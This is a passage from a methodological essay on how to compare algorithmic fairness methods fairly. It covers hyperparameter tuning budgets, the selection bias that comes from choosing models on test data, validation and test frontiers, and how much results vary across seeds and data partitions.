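with both measures between 0 and 1. Fairband can set α automatically, as 0.5 + 0.5 × (average fairness so far − average accuracy so far). If the models average 0.8 on accuracy and 0.4 on fairness, α becomes 0.3, which pushes the search towards fairer models. Dropping weak candidates early saves a lot of computing time: the algorithm on which Fairband builds can try 128 configurations with the budget that random search spends on 21. But it assumes that a configuration's rank on a little data predicts its rank on all of it. That is a risky assumption when comparing different fairness methods, since one may need more data than another before its gap starts to fall.

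An untreated model therefore has its own trade-off curve, which the experimenter can trace by varying the training settings. A fairness method should beat that whole curve, because a single point on it is too easy to beat, especially if the experimenter chose that point for accuracy alone.

### Four ways to choose the settings

Suppose methods A and B can both reduce the fairness gap to 0.05, and the only training setting is the learning rate. The table gives invented accuracies for both methods at that gap, and for the untreated model, whose gap is not limited.

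| Learning rate | Untreated model | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 0.001 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

**One fixed default for all.** This design takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it favours whichever method the default happens to suit. B wins by four points if the default is 0.01, but A wins by two if it is 0.001. *FairPrep* (Schelter, He and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on 118 firefighters' promotion results in which numerical features were left on their original scales. Decision trees were unaffected, but logistic regression often did worse than random guessing. A benchmark that left features unscaled by default would have made any fairness method built on logistic regression look useless.

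**Settings tuned on the untreated model and then shared.** The untreated model does best at a learning rate of 0.001, so both methods get 0.001 and A wins by two points. Defrance and colleagues chose their settings this way in ABCFair. This design guarantees a strong baseline, and it suits postprocessing methods, which leave the trained model unchanged. It disadvantages methods that change the training. For example, a penalty with a weight of 10 contributes ten times as much to the gradient as it does with a weight of 1, so a learning rate that worked without the penalty may now be too high. The design therefore tends to overstate how much accuracy is lost by making a model fairer.

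**Separate tuning for each method.** A gets a learning rate of 0.001, B gets 0.01, and B wins by one point. This comes closest to what a user would do, because someone who adopts B doesn't have to keep A's learning rate. The bias comes from unequal effort, since researchers know their own method best and may try more values for it or choose better ranges. Readers can't correct for this bias unless the paper reports how many configurations each method received.

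**Equal random search** gives every method the same number of randomly drawn configurations. With two of the three learning rates drawn at random, the best result averages 0.807 for A and 0.810 for B. The experimenter can no longer favour a method by trying more values for it, but still has to choose the ranges carefully. The comparison is still biased towards methods that work at most settings, because a few random trials are enough for them. Methods with extra parameters also have to spread the same number of trials over a larger space.

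Equal random search is the best default of the four if there are enough trials. Sharing the untreated model's settings is acceptable when each training run takes a lot of compute, but then the conclusion applies only to those settings.

### How tuning changed the rankings

Researchers have disagreed about tuning since at least 2019. That year, Schelter and colleagues inspected the code that Friedler and colleagues had used to compare fairness methods. The code tuned the fairness methods' parameters but left the baseline algorithms at their default settings, even when preprocessing and postprocessing methods ran on top of them. Friedler and colleagues had reported that accuracy and fairness varied widely across random partitions, and Schelter and colleagues suspected that the lack of tuning was the cause.

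They tested this on the German credit data, which covers 1,000 people, with groups defined by sex. The base models were logistic regression and decision trees, either left at their defaults or tuned by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training data into five parts and holds out each in turn. Tuning covered 12 configurations for logistic regression and 72 for decision trees. They combined the models with two preprocessing and two postprocessing methods, and made 1,344 runs in total with 16 random seeds. In many cases the tuned models were more accurate and their fairness varied less between runs. This was true of tuned decision trees with both preprocessing methods, for instance, when fairness was measured by the ratio of selection rates.

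The result makes untuned baselines hard to defend, but it doesn't fully explain the earlier variation. Schelter and colleagues could not reproduce the figures of Friedler and colleagues directly, although they saw a similar amount of variation at default settings. Their test sets also held only 200 people each, so much of the variation would remain however well they tuned the models.

Han and colleagues created the Fair Fairness Benchmark (FFB), presented at ICLR in 2024, to standardise experiments after observing that published accuracies on Adult differed by up to 17 points between papers. FFB gives every method the same data preparation, optimiser, learning rate schedule and network design, with a batch size that depends only on the dataset. It varies the fairness strength widely, with 15 values for HSIC and 10 for LAFTR, but uses one set of training settings per dataset. The paper gives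 the learning rate in those settings inconsistently, as 0.001 in one place and 0.01 in another. After scaling each result by the untreated model's and pooling the datasets, Han and colleagues concluded that HSIC had the best trade-off overall. It did especially well on tabular data and less well on images.

Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues (2025), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, asked whether that ranking would survive a change of settings. They reused the FFB code with its seven fairness methods on seven tabular datasets, and ran every method at seven combinations of batch size, learning rate and network architecture. For Adult, the combinations were:

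| Batch size | Learning rate | Hidden layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 0.01 | 512, 256 |
| 1,024 | 0.01 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 0.01 | 512, 256, 256, 64 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 512, 256 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 512, 256 |
| 4,096 | 0.01 | 512, 256 |
| 4,096 | 0.1 | 512, 256 |

Each method also had three fairness strengths, which makes 21 configurations per dataset, and the runs were repeated with different seeds. All methods received an equal search, over a fixed grid instead of random draws.

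On Adult, HSIC did better than the other methods at the settings used in FFB, but at other settings Prejudice Remover and DiffDP matched or beat it. With the largest batches and the highest learning rate, most of the methods that had done well elsewhere failed to converge, while the two adversarial methods, which had not stood out before, reached good fairness scores. HSIC also lost its lead on COMPAS and German, which Ganesh and colleagues convincingly attribute to batch size. HSIC estimates statistical dependence by comparing pairs of examples within a batch, and the default batch size is 32 for these two small datasets, against 1,024 for Adult. Most FFB datasets are large, so pooling the results hid this weakness. Batch size may therefore matter a lot to a method that measures dependence within each batch, even if it matters little to an untreated model, as in the image experiments.

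Their explanation for LAFTR's unusually good results on COMPAS is weaker. They suggest that LAFTR performs poorly with many input features and that COMPAS has the fewest. But Han and colleagues list 405 features for COMPAS after preprocessing and only 101 for Adult, where LAFTR did not stand out.

Ganesh and colleagues then pooled each method's runs and kept only the Pareto frontier. Several methods were competitive on almost every dataset. DiffDP, Prejudice Remover and HSIC did very well on Adult, and all seven methods performed similarly on German. They conclude that most methods can perform comparably once tuned, and that the choice of settings can sometimes make one method look better than the rest.

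This is good evidence that HSIC is not the best method in general. It is weaker evidence that the methods are equally good, because Ganesh and colleagues judged the frontiers from plots without a statistical test, and German is so small that even methods of different quality could look alike. They also do not say which data they used to filter the frontiers. FFB, whose setup they borrowed, has a training set and a test set but no validation set, so they probably picked the best models by their test results. That would make every method look better than it is, especially those whose results vary most between runs, since they have more lucky runs to pick from. A user who had to choose a model before seeing its test results might do worse than the frontiers suggest.

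The 2026 benchmark by Tan and colleagues tunes every method separately on validation data. It covers 13 methods and an untreated baseline on seven image datasets, with 100 to 200 search steps for each method on each dataset. The searches cover two optimisers, the learning rate, the weight decay and each method's own parameters, and took over 10,000 GPU hours in total. Most methods did not reliably beat the tuned baseline, and none was best on every dataset. The most consistent improvement came from RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotations to the training images and was not designed for fairness.

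These conclusions depend on how Tan and colleagues selected the models. They looked for fairness "without harm", preferring models that were more accurate for both groups than the baseline, and then chose among those by the difference in accuracy between groups. That rule is hard on methods that target demographic parity. On the face photographs of CelebA, with wavy hair as the label, the results were:

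| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untreated model | 86.6% | 32.8 points |
| RandAugment | 86.7% | 32.6 points |
| GapReg | 85.6% | 24.1 points |
| MCDP | 80.3% | 6.9 points |

GapReg and MCDP, which both add a fairness penalty to the training loss, cut the demographic parity gap far more than RandAugment did. A user who needs a small gap would get little from the tuned baseline here. Because the benchmark selects one model per run by this rule, it can't show whether GapReg would beat MCDP at a gap of 15 points.

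Even this baseline could have been tuned further. On Fitz17k, a set of skin images, RandAugment reached an AUC of 91.3% against 89.7% for the untreated model, but the main search covered only SGD and Adam. When Tan and colleagues trained the untreated model with AdamW in a separate experiment, it reached 91.4%, with a smaller difference between groups than RandAugment had. RandAugment might also improve with AdamW, so the methods could still differ, but changing the optimiser raised the untreated model's AUC by at least as much as RandAugment's lead in the main results.

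The benchmark also includes large vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Tan and colleagues tested these without training them, so there was no learning rate to tune, but the wording of the question can also change the results. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, the accuracy gap between men and women on CelebA was 1.8 points with the original question and 23.6 points with one of two rewordings. Most models changed much less. Still, comparing a classifier tuned over 100 search steps with a model given one prompt gives the classifier a large tuning advantage.

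### How many trials are enough?

Random search makes this question easy to answer roughly. Let p be the share of configurations in the search range that are good, by whatever standard the experimenter sets. One random trial misses the good ones with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one good configuration is therefore

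1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A p of 5% is quite plausible. Tan and colleagues drew learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.01 on a logarithmic scale, so each factor of ten was equally likely. If a method worked well only with learning rates between 0.001 and 0.002, a tenth of the draws would be good. If it also needed one particular optimiser out of two, the share would fall to 5%.

| Share of good configurations | 10 trials | 50 trials | 200 trials |
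| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |

With 10 trials each, a method that works well at 20% of its settings will usually look good, while one that works well at 2% will usually look bad, even if its best model is better. With 200 trials each, the search will usually find a good configuration for both. Cruz and Hardt used 50 random configurations per algorithm in a large comparison, which is reasonable for a moderately sensitive method. To have a 95% chance of trying at least one good configuration, an experimenter needs 59 random trials if 5% of configurations are good and 299 if 1% are.

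The same arithmetic shows why unequal budgets matter most for sensitive methods. If 1% of configurations are good, 100 random trials have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and 200 trials have an 87% chance. Tan and colleagues let the number of trials differ by this much between methods. However, they used Bayesian search, which learns from earlier trials, so these percentages don't apply exactly.

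A trade-off curve needs more tuning trials than a single model. If an experimenter spreads 50 trials evenly over ten fairness strengths, each strength gets five. If 5% of settings are good, the chance of finding at least one at a given strength is only 23%. On average, about two of the ten points on the curve would come from well-tuned models. The others would lie below the curve that the method can reach, and the plot would show dips caused by too little tuning rather than by the fairness strength.

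Running 50 trials at each of ten strengths would fix this but takes 500 training runs. On Adult, at the 100 seconds per run that Ganesh and colleagues report for DiffDP, that is about 14 hours for one method. On their employment dataset, at nearly 14 minutes per run, it is almost five days. Searching thoroughly at only three strengths (weak, medium and strong) and using the best few settings from each at the neighbouring strengths takes less compute. This works if good settings change gradually with the strength, which the experimenter can check by seeing whether the best settings from the three searches are similar.

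### Reporting results for every budget

No single budget is right for every reader, since some can afford 10 trials and others 500. In 2019, Dodge and colleagues proposed that researchers report the best validation result they would expect from each number of trials up to the number they ran. This requires no extra training. With N trials sorted from the worst score v₁ to the best score v_N, the expected best of n random draws is

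the sum over i of vᵢ × [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ].

The bracket is the probability that vᵢ is the highest score drawn. The formula assumes that the same trial can come up more than once, which makes the estimate slightly low when n is close to N.

Suppose method C scores 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 in four trials, and method D scores 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85.

| Trials drawn | Expected best, C | Expected best, D |
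| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.815 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.821 | 0.806 |
| 3 | 0.824 | 0.822 |
| 4 | 0.826 | 0.831 |

C is the better choice for someone who can run up to three trials, and D for someone who can run four. Reporting only the best scores, 0.83 and 0.85, would hide this. A real analysis needs many more than four trials, because the right-hand end of such a curve depends heavily on one or two top scores.

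Fairness comparisons have two objectives, so a single score per trial is not enough. One can set a limit on the fairness gap, such as 0.05, and count a trial's accuracy only if its gap is within the limit. For demographic parity, trials that exceed it can be assigned the accuracy of a classifier that gives everyone the same decision, because that classifier always meets the limit. The formula then works as before. Repeating the calculation for limits of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 shows how much tuning a method needs at each level of fairness. Some methods may need far more under stricter limits.

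The other solution is to score the whole frontier by its hypervolume. The experimenter draws n of the N trials at random, computes the hypervolume of their frontier, and averages over many draws. The formula doesn't apply, because the hypervolume of several models depends on how they complement each other. For models A to F from the first hypervolume example, with the original reference point, the average rises from 0.0141 for one model to 0.0197 for two different models and 0.0265 for all six. The gap limits are easier to interpret and show where on the curve a method is hard to tune, so they are the better choice if there is room for only one of the two.

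Choosing the best of many trials on validation data inflates the chosen scores, and longer searches inflate them more.

### Equal trials or equal computing time?

The same number of trials can take much longer for one method than for another. On the KDD Census data, Ganesh and colleagues measured 6 minutes 50 seconds for a run of DiffDP and 10 minutes 5 seconds for a run of HSIC. Fifty trials of HSIC take about 8 hours 24 minutes, in which DiffDP could finish 73. If 5% of configurations are good for both methods, the chance of finding at least one is 92% for HSIC and 98% for DiffDP. In the time HSIC takes to run ten trials, DiffDP could finish 14, and the chances are 40% and 51%. The choice between equal trials and equal time matters more when budgets are small. It makes no difference on COMPAS, where every method takes about 30 seconds.

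Giving each method the same number of trials is better for finding out how good its models can be, because running time depends on the hardware and on how carefully someone wrote the code, and a slow research implementation may later become much faster. Giving each method the same amount of time is better for a team with fixed computing power, which can run fewer trials of a slower method. Ganesh and colleagues recommend DiffDP when computing time is scarce, since it was competitive with HSIC and Prejudice Remover and ran about as fast as the untreated model.

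Postprocessing makes the choice harder because it produces every point on the curve from one trained model. With 50 training runs, a threshold method can try 50 different training settings, while a penalty method that needs a run for each of ten fairness strengths can try only five. Needing fewer runs is an advantage for the user, but a comparison at 50 runs each doesn't show how good the penalty method would be with proper tuning. Giving both methods 50 training settings, however many runs that takes, shows how good each method is. A second comparison at equal time shows how much the threshold method benefits from needing fewer runs.

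Both comparisons can come from the same experiment. The paper can plot results against the number of training settings tried and state the average time needed to produce a full curve for one setting. Readers can then multiply the number of settings by this time to compare the methods at whatever amount of computing time they have.

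## Which data should choose the models, and which should score them?

Experimenters should use the validation set to choose the models, including every point on the frontier, and use the test set only to score the chosen ones. Many instead plot the frontier of all their models' test results, as Ganesh and colleagues probably did. A model can get onto such a frontier through luck on that test set. The method with the most configurations has the most chances to be lucky, so it usually gains the most.

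### Twenty equal models

Suppose a method produces 20 models with the same accuracy and a true fairness gap of 0.10 each. The experimenter measures each gap with a standard error of 0.03, which is about right for demographic parity on a test set of 1,000 people, split evenly between two groups, when the model selects around 30% of them. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the smallest of 20 measurements falls on average 1.87 standard errors below the true value. The expected smallest gap is therefore

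0.10 − 1.87 × 0.03 ≈ 0.044.

The plot would show a model whose gap is less than half the true gap of any of the 20 models. If the experimenter instead picks the model with the smallest gap on validation data and measures its gap on test data, the expected result is 0.10, because luck on one set of people doesn't carry over to another.

| Number of equal models | Expected smallest gap |
| --- | --- |
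| 1 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 0.054 |
| 20 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 0.025 |

Two identical methods would appear to differ by almost 0.03 if one contributed 10 configurations and the other 100.

In practice the errors are not independent, because the experimenter measures every model on the same people. A test set that happens to lower one model's gap will also lower the gaps of similar models. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the expected smallest gap of 20 models is about 0.072. The bias therefore depends on how many models a method has and how much they differ.

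Selection causes the same problem with fairness limits. If the 20 models have independent errors and the limit is 0.05, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them appears to meet it, though none actually does. On new data, that model would pass only about 5% of the time. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) saw failures of this kind in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*. They compared methods that turn raw data into features from which later classifiers should make fair predictions, and tuned each method to keep the demographic parity gap within a limit on validation data. At least four of the six existing methods could meet the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data. Selection is probably not the only cause, since a model whose true gap equals the limit will exceed it on about half of all test sets.

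The FRG method sets aside some data for a statistical test of fairness and tests only one candidate model on it. If the candidate fails, FRG returns no model, because repeated testing would eventually let a candidate pass by chance.

### How much does selection inflate the results?

Choosing models on the test set can inflate accuracy only slightly. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and text benchmarks. For each of eight architectures per benchmark, they ran 30 searches, each with 30 random configurations and a new split of the data. They picked the best configuration from each search by validation accuracy and again by test accuracy. Picking by test accuracy raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and by 0.7 to 1.6 points on MNIST-1D, a set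 of synthetic signals. In almost half of the CIFAR-10 searches, both choices had the same test accuracy, nearly always because they were the same configuration. The ranking of the architectures stayed the same on three benchmarks, and on the other two a single pair of neighbours swapped places.

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is fairly harmless when everyone does it, and they encourage researchers to report it openly. Their evidence is good for the case they tested, where every architecture had the same number of trials. However, it is not safe to compare models tuned on the test set with models tuned on validation data. On MNIST-1D, the third-best network scores 64.75% when tuned on the test set, while the best network scores 64.59% when tuned on validation data. Tuning on the test set is also likely to distort fairness gaps more than accuracy, because a gap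 depends on how the model treats the smaller group, which may have few people in the test set.

Giving each method the same number of trials doesn't guarantee that their validation scores will be equally inflated either. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) analysed 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each, and estimated how far the winning configuration's validation score overstated its test score. For an elastic net (a regularised linear model) tuned for accuracy on 500 examples with a single validation split, the overstatement was about 3.0 percentage points. For CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, it was 2.1 points larger. Fairness methods can differ as much as these two algorithms do, so a comparison that picks and scores models on the same data may favour the more flexible method even when each method gets the same number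 of trials.

In that analysis, using 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the overstatement by 2.6 points, and replacing the single split with five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation cut it by 2.8.

A long search can also end with a worse model than one it had already found, because a new configuration can beat an earlier one on validation data but do worse on new data. Schneider and colleagues call this overtuning. Among the published searches they examined that had found a real improvement at some point, about 60% showed no overtuning, but 10% ended with a configuration worse than the one they started from. Choosing on validation data does not prevent overtuning, but an untouched test set will reveal it.

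### When a validation frontier meets test data

Scoring a single chosen model on the test set is simple. A frontier is harder to score, because models that did not dominate each other on validation data may do so on test data. In the earlier invented example, models A, B, D and E formed the frontier. Suppose their measurements came from the validation set.

| Model | Validation accuracy | Validation gap | Test accuracy | Test gap |
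| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| E | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.05 |

On the test set, D dominates B. Dropping B from the plot would be a mistake, because a user who had seen only the validation results might well have picked it. Redrawing the frontier from the test scores of all six models would be worse. Model C, which B dominated on the validation data, might reach an accuracy of 0.83 and a gap of 0.12 on the test set and join the frontier, although nobody following the validation results would have chosen it.

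Feurer and colleagues describe both problems in *Mind the Gap*, which appeared in 2023 conference proceedings. They point out that a search method could exploit the second one by returning as many models as possible and letting the test set sort them out. Their solution starts from the validation frontier and computes two frontiers on the test set:

- The optimistic frontier contains the models that no other model from the validation frontier dominates on the test set.
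- The pessimistic frontier contains the models that dominate no other model from the validation frontier on the test set.

In the example, the optimistic frontier is A, D and E, and the pessimistic one is A, B and E. With the original reference point, their hypervolumes are 0.0222 and 0.0194, compared with 0.0265 for the validation frontier. Feurer and colleagues call the difference between the two test hypervolumes, here 0.0028, the approximation gap. It is zero if no chosen model dominates another on the test set. The pessimistic value applies to a user who picks the worse model whenever one dominates another.

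They tried this on the German credit data, with only 200 people in each of the validation and test sets. The objectives were precision (the share of predicted positives that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds). They used random search to tune a random forest and a linear model. One of the tuned settings was the weight of the rarer class, which shifts a model between precision and recall much as a fairness strength shifts it between accuracy and fairness. Under their hypervolume rule, one model beats the other if its pessimistic value is higher than the other's optimistic value.

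| Trials | Forest, validation | Forest, test (pessimistic to optimistic) | Linear, validation | Linear, test (pessimistic to optimistic) | Better by the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.565 to 0.583 | 0.580 | 0.597 to 0.599 | linear model |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.597 to 0.613 | 0.594 | 0.563 to 0.580 | forest |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.606 to 0.627 | 0.633 | 0.586 to 0.599 | forest |
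| 500 | 0.656 | 0.572 to 0.638 | 0.634 | 0.564 to 0.592 | neither |

The validation hypervolume can only rise as the search continues, but the test values can fall. Between 200 and 500 trials, the forest's validation hypervolume rose from 0.643 to 0.656 while its pessimistic test hypervolume fell from 0.606 to 0.572. Its approximation gap reached 0.066, five times the validation improvement. The linear model did worse on both test measures after the same extra trials.

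Which model wins also depends on when the search stops. The linear model wins after 50 trials and the forest after 200, but after 500 their ranges overlap. Feurer and colleagues write that no statement is possible at 100 trials, but the values they report show the forest winning there too, since its pessimistic value (0.597) is higher than the linear model's optimistic value (0.580). Someone who looked only at validation hypervolumes would have preferred the forest from 100 trials on, without knowing that the result at 500 was uncertain.

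The result at 200 trials is clear but has limits. Feurer and colleagues found that the forest's pessimistic frontier did not dominate the linear model's optimistic one, since some linear models offered combinations of precision and recall that no forest beat. The experiment also used only one small dataset and one split. The range from pessimistic to optimistic reflects only disagreement about which models dominate which, so it is not a confidence interval, and another test set could move both ends.

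Feurer and colleagues left fairness to future work, so the sizes in the table are weak evidence about fairness experiments. The cause of the problem is the same, though, because accuracy and the fairness gap are both measured with noise. Noise in the gap may easily break up a frontier. Suppose two neighbouring models have true gaps 0.02 apart and independent errors with a standard error of 0.03. Their measured gaps will swap order on about a third of test sets, and if the less accurate model then has the larger gap, the other dominates it. A curve with many closely spaced points will break up more than a sparse one, so the approximation gap is easiest to compare between methods that contribute the same number of points.

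A plot should show every model from the validation frontier at its test-set position, with hollow markers for those that another chosen model dominates on the test set.

### Equal access to held-out data

A penalty method can fit its model on training data alone, but a postprocessing method also needs data to set its thresholds. The training data are a poor choice because a model's scores tend to be overconfident for people it was trained on, so many experimenters use the validation set instead. The method then appears close to its fairness target on the validation set because its thresholds were fitted to that data.

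The true gap can be quite different from the gap measured on the data used to set the thresholds. Suppose postprocessing uses 100 people from a group to set a threshold that selects exactly 30% of them. Among new people from that group, the same threshold could plausibly select anywhere from 21% to 39%. If the validation set is used both to fit the thresholds and to choose the frontier, postprocessing will look fairer at the selection stage than a penalty method of equal quality.

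A separate calibration set solves this. With 10,000 people, the experimenter might reserve 2,000 for testing, 1,500 for validation and 1,000 for calibration, leaving 5,500 for training. The postprocessing method trains on the 5,500 and sets its thresholds on the 1,000. The penalty method has no thresholds to set, so it can train on all 6,500. Both methods then use the same number of people, and neither uses the validation set before selection. Alternatively, the experimenter can train both methods on the 5,500. They can then share a base model, which better isolates the effect of the fairness method, but the penalty method loses 1,000 people it could have trained on. The equal-data design is closer to what a user would do.

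Luo and colleagues set aside a tenth of FRG's own training set for its fairness test, so FRG had no more data than the methods they compared it with. Extra splits have drawbacks, especially for small datasets. Schneider and colleagues report that Lévesque found in 2018 that holding out one more set just to pick the final configuration made the resulting models worse on new data.

Early stopping also uses validation data. It ends training when validation performance stops improving, or keeps the best of many saved versions of the model. A method that saves 100 versions and keeps the best has compared 100 models, even if it counts as one training run in the paper. All methods should therefore save versions equally often and choose between them by the same criterion. If one method keeps the most accurate version and another keeps the most accurate version within a fairness limit, the second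 gets an extra round of selection for fairness.

Measuring a fairness gap on validation data requires everyone's group label, so an experimenter who tunes a method by that gap has used the labels, even if the method is meant to work without them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity*, compared methods that use group labels with methods that don't on predicting continuous outcomes, measuring fairness by the error in the worst-off group. One baseline, ARL, needs no predefined groups and gives more weight to people whose outcomes it predicts badly. Another limits the error within each known group, and Liu and colleagues chose that limit mainly by the worst group's validation error, which also requires group labels.

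A method that trains on group labels can reasonably use them for selection too. For a method that trains without them, the experimenter can run the selection twice, once by overall accuracy alone and once using the fairness gap as well. The first result applies to an organisation that has no group labels, and the second to one that has them for a small validation sample. Measuring the gap still requires group labels on the test set in both cases. A paper should state how many people with group labels each method used for training, calibration and selection.

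### Nested selection

On a small dataset, a single validation set makes for noisy choices. Cross-validation reduces the noise, but the scores of the winning configurations are still too good if the experimenter also reports them as results. Nested selection keeps the two jobs apart by using one loop of cross-validation inside another:

1. Divide the data into five outer parts and set one aside as the test set.
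2. Run five-fold cross-validation on the other four parts with every configuration, and average each one's accuracy and fairness gap.
3. Find the frontier of these averages.
4. Retrain the frontier configurations on all four parts and score them on the outer part.
5. Repeat with each of the other outer parts as the test set.

Any step that learns from data, such as setting group thresholds, has to happen inside the inner loop. Each group should also be spread evenly across the folds, since a fold with only a handful of people from one group gives a nearly useless estimate of the gap between groups.

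The main objection to nested cross-validation is the amount of computation. The earlier search of 50 trials at each of ten fairness strengths would grow from 500 training runs to 500 × 5 × 5 = 12,500, before any retraining. That is manageable for logistic regression but impractical for large image models, whose datasets are usually big enough for a fixed validation set anyway. Each outer fold may also produce a frontier with different configurations, so the result describes the method together with its search and doesn't provide a single model ready for use.

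Liu and colleagues chose their settings on a held-out fifth of the training data, then retrained on the whole training set and scored the new models on an untouched test set. The extra data usually help, but nobody has validated the retrained models. A penalty weight that gave a gap of 0.05 before retraining may give 0.07 afterwards. A comparison should use retraining for all of its methods or for none of them.

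### How recent papers choose their frontiers

*Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, a 2026 study, uses separate data to select and score models. It runs a separate search for each of several weights on fairness. Fairness here means that men and women receive similar distributions of predicted scores. The study then finds the frontier of the winning configurations on validation data, picks one of them by a fixed rule, retrains it on the full training set and scores it once on the test set. The final score is free of selection bias, but because only one configuration is tested, the study cannot show how the rest of the curve would have held up on the test data.

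Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025), in *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, produced a whole trade-off curve without using the test set to choose models. Their method trains fair classifiers while limiting what the model can reveal about any one person in the data. For each fairness target, fixed in advance, they searched for the settings with the best validation accuracy among those that met the target. They then trained 20 new models with these settings and reported all their test results. The comparison with other methods is less consistent, because they copied some baseline results from an earlier paper, and those baselines did not go through the same selection.

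Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, used the test set to determine which models were on the frontier. They compared three ways of weighting the training examples for a random forest: equal weights, weights from a fixed formula, and weights evolved by a genetic algorithm that repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates. Each approach produced 1,000 models on each of 20 random splits. The genetic algorithm correctly used cross-validation on the training data to evaluate its candidates. But for the final comparison, they scored all 1,000 models on the test set and computed the hypervolume of the resulting frontier. For accuracy and demographic parity, the evolved weights had a significantly larger hypervolume than both alternatives on 10 of 11 datasets.

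Selection may have biased the methods' results by different amounts, even though their budgets were equal. With equal weights or the fixed formula, the 1,000 forests differed only in their random seeds, so their predictions, and the errors in their measured gaps, were probably very similar. The evolved weights produced more varied models, so choosing their frontier on the test set gave more opportunity to select models that scored well by chance. This matters most on the smallest datasets, one of which has only 303 patients. Some of the advantage is surely real, since varying the weights allows a method to offer different trade-offs. Saini and colleagues could separate the real advantage from the selection bias without a new search by scoring the equal-weight and fixed-formula forests by cross-validation as well, choosing all three frontiers from those scores, and then computing the optimistic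 and pessimistic hypervolumes on the test data.

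## What do repeated random partitions measure, and how many are needed?

Repeated random partitions measure how much a trade-off curve depends on which people are assigned to the training, validation and test sets. Ten to twenty partitions are enough for most comparisons. More partitions reduce the uncertainty very little, and reducing it much further requires a larger dataset.

### Three sources of variation

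A repeated experiment can reveal different sources of variation depending on what it redraws. Suppose one configuration of a fairness method gives fairness gaps of 0.04 and 0.11 in two runs. Different training rows may have produced a different model. A different seed may have done the same by changing the initial weights and batch order. Or the two models may be equally fair, and one looked worse because the test set contained different people.

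| What the experimenter redraws | Training rows | Seed | Test rows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed only | same | new | same |
| Training set only | new | same or new | same |
| Test set only, for a finished model | same | same | new |
| Whole partition, with a new seed | new | new | new |

Many experimenters change only the seed. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), which adds group annotations to a set of face photographs, used three training runs per model and one fixed test set. Averages over seeds alone can look much more certain than they are. If seeds, training rows and test rows contribute independent standard deviations of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.058 to a fairness gap, the total standard deviation is √(0.02² + 0.03² + 0.058²) ≈ 0.068, but changing only the seed would show just 0.02.

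Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) explain in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* why more seeds can't close this gap. Part of the error in a test score is specific to one training run, and averaging over seeds shrinks it. The rest comes from which people are in the test set, and every model trained on that partition shares it. For a method with no randomness, such as ordinary logistic regression, new seeds don't change the result.

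Resampling only the test set takes seconds because it needs no retraining. It suits an organisation that has already chosen a model and wants to know how it would perform on other people. Comparing methods requires redrawing the whole partition, because users will train the method on their own data.

### How much the seed matters

In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023), Ganesh, Chang and colleagues separated the effects of the two main things a seed controls. They trained a small neural network to predict income from US census data, with gender as the group, and used the same partition in every run. In 50 runs they changed only the initial weights, and in another 50 only the order of the training examples. They measured the equalized odds gap, in its averaged form, after each pass through the data from the 100th to the 300th.

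The gaps of runs that shared a data order had a correlation of 0.94 on average, while the correlation was 0.04 for runs that shared initial weights but not data order. The pattern was the same on a census employment task and on CelebA. The gap depended mostly on the most recent batches, and predictions changed most for people from the groups that were rarest in the training data. Among women with high incomes, the share whose prediction changed at least once late in training was almost twice that of any other combination of gender and income.

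Ganesh and colleagues also found that the gaps at different epochs (passes through the data) of a single run had nearly the same distribution as the final gaps of 200 separate runs. They suggest using one run in place of many, which would save a lot of computing time for large networks. They never changed the partition, so the shortcut covers only seed variation. It may also fail when the learning rate shrinks towards the end of training, because late epochs then differ less from one another.

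### How much the training rows matter

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied the training rows. They resampled the training set 101 times with replacement, trained a model on each sample, and compared the models' predictions for the same test people. They repeated this on ten partitions. Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of the models agree about a person. If B₀ of the B models predict 0 and B₁ predict 1, it equals

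1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

With 101 models, an even split gives a self-consistency of about 0.5, and a split of 83 to 18 gives 0.70. For random forests on COMPAS, about half of the test people had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, meaning that models trained on different samples split almost evenly on what to predict for them.

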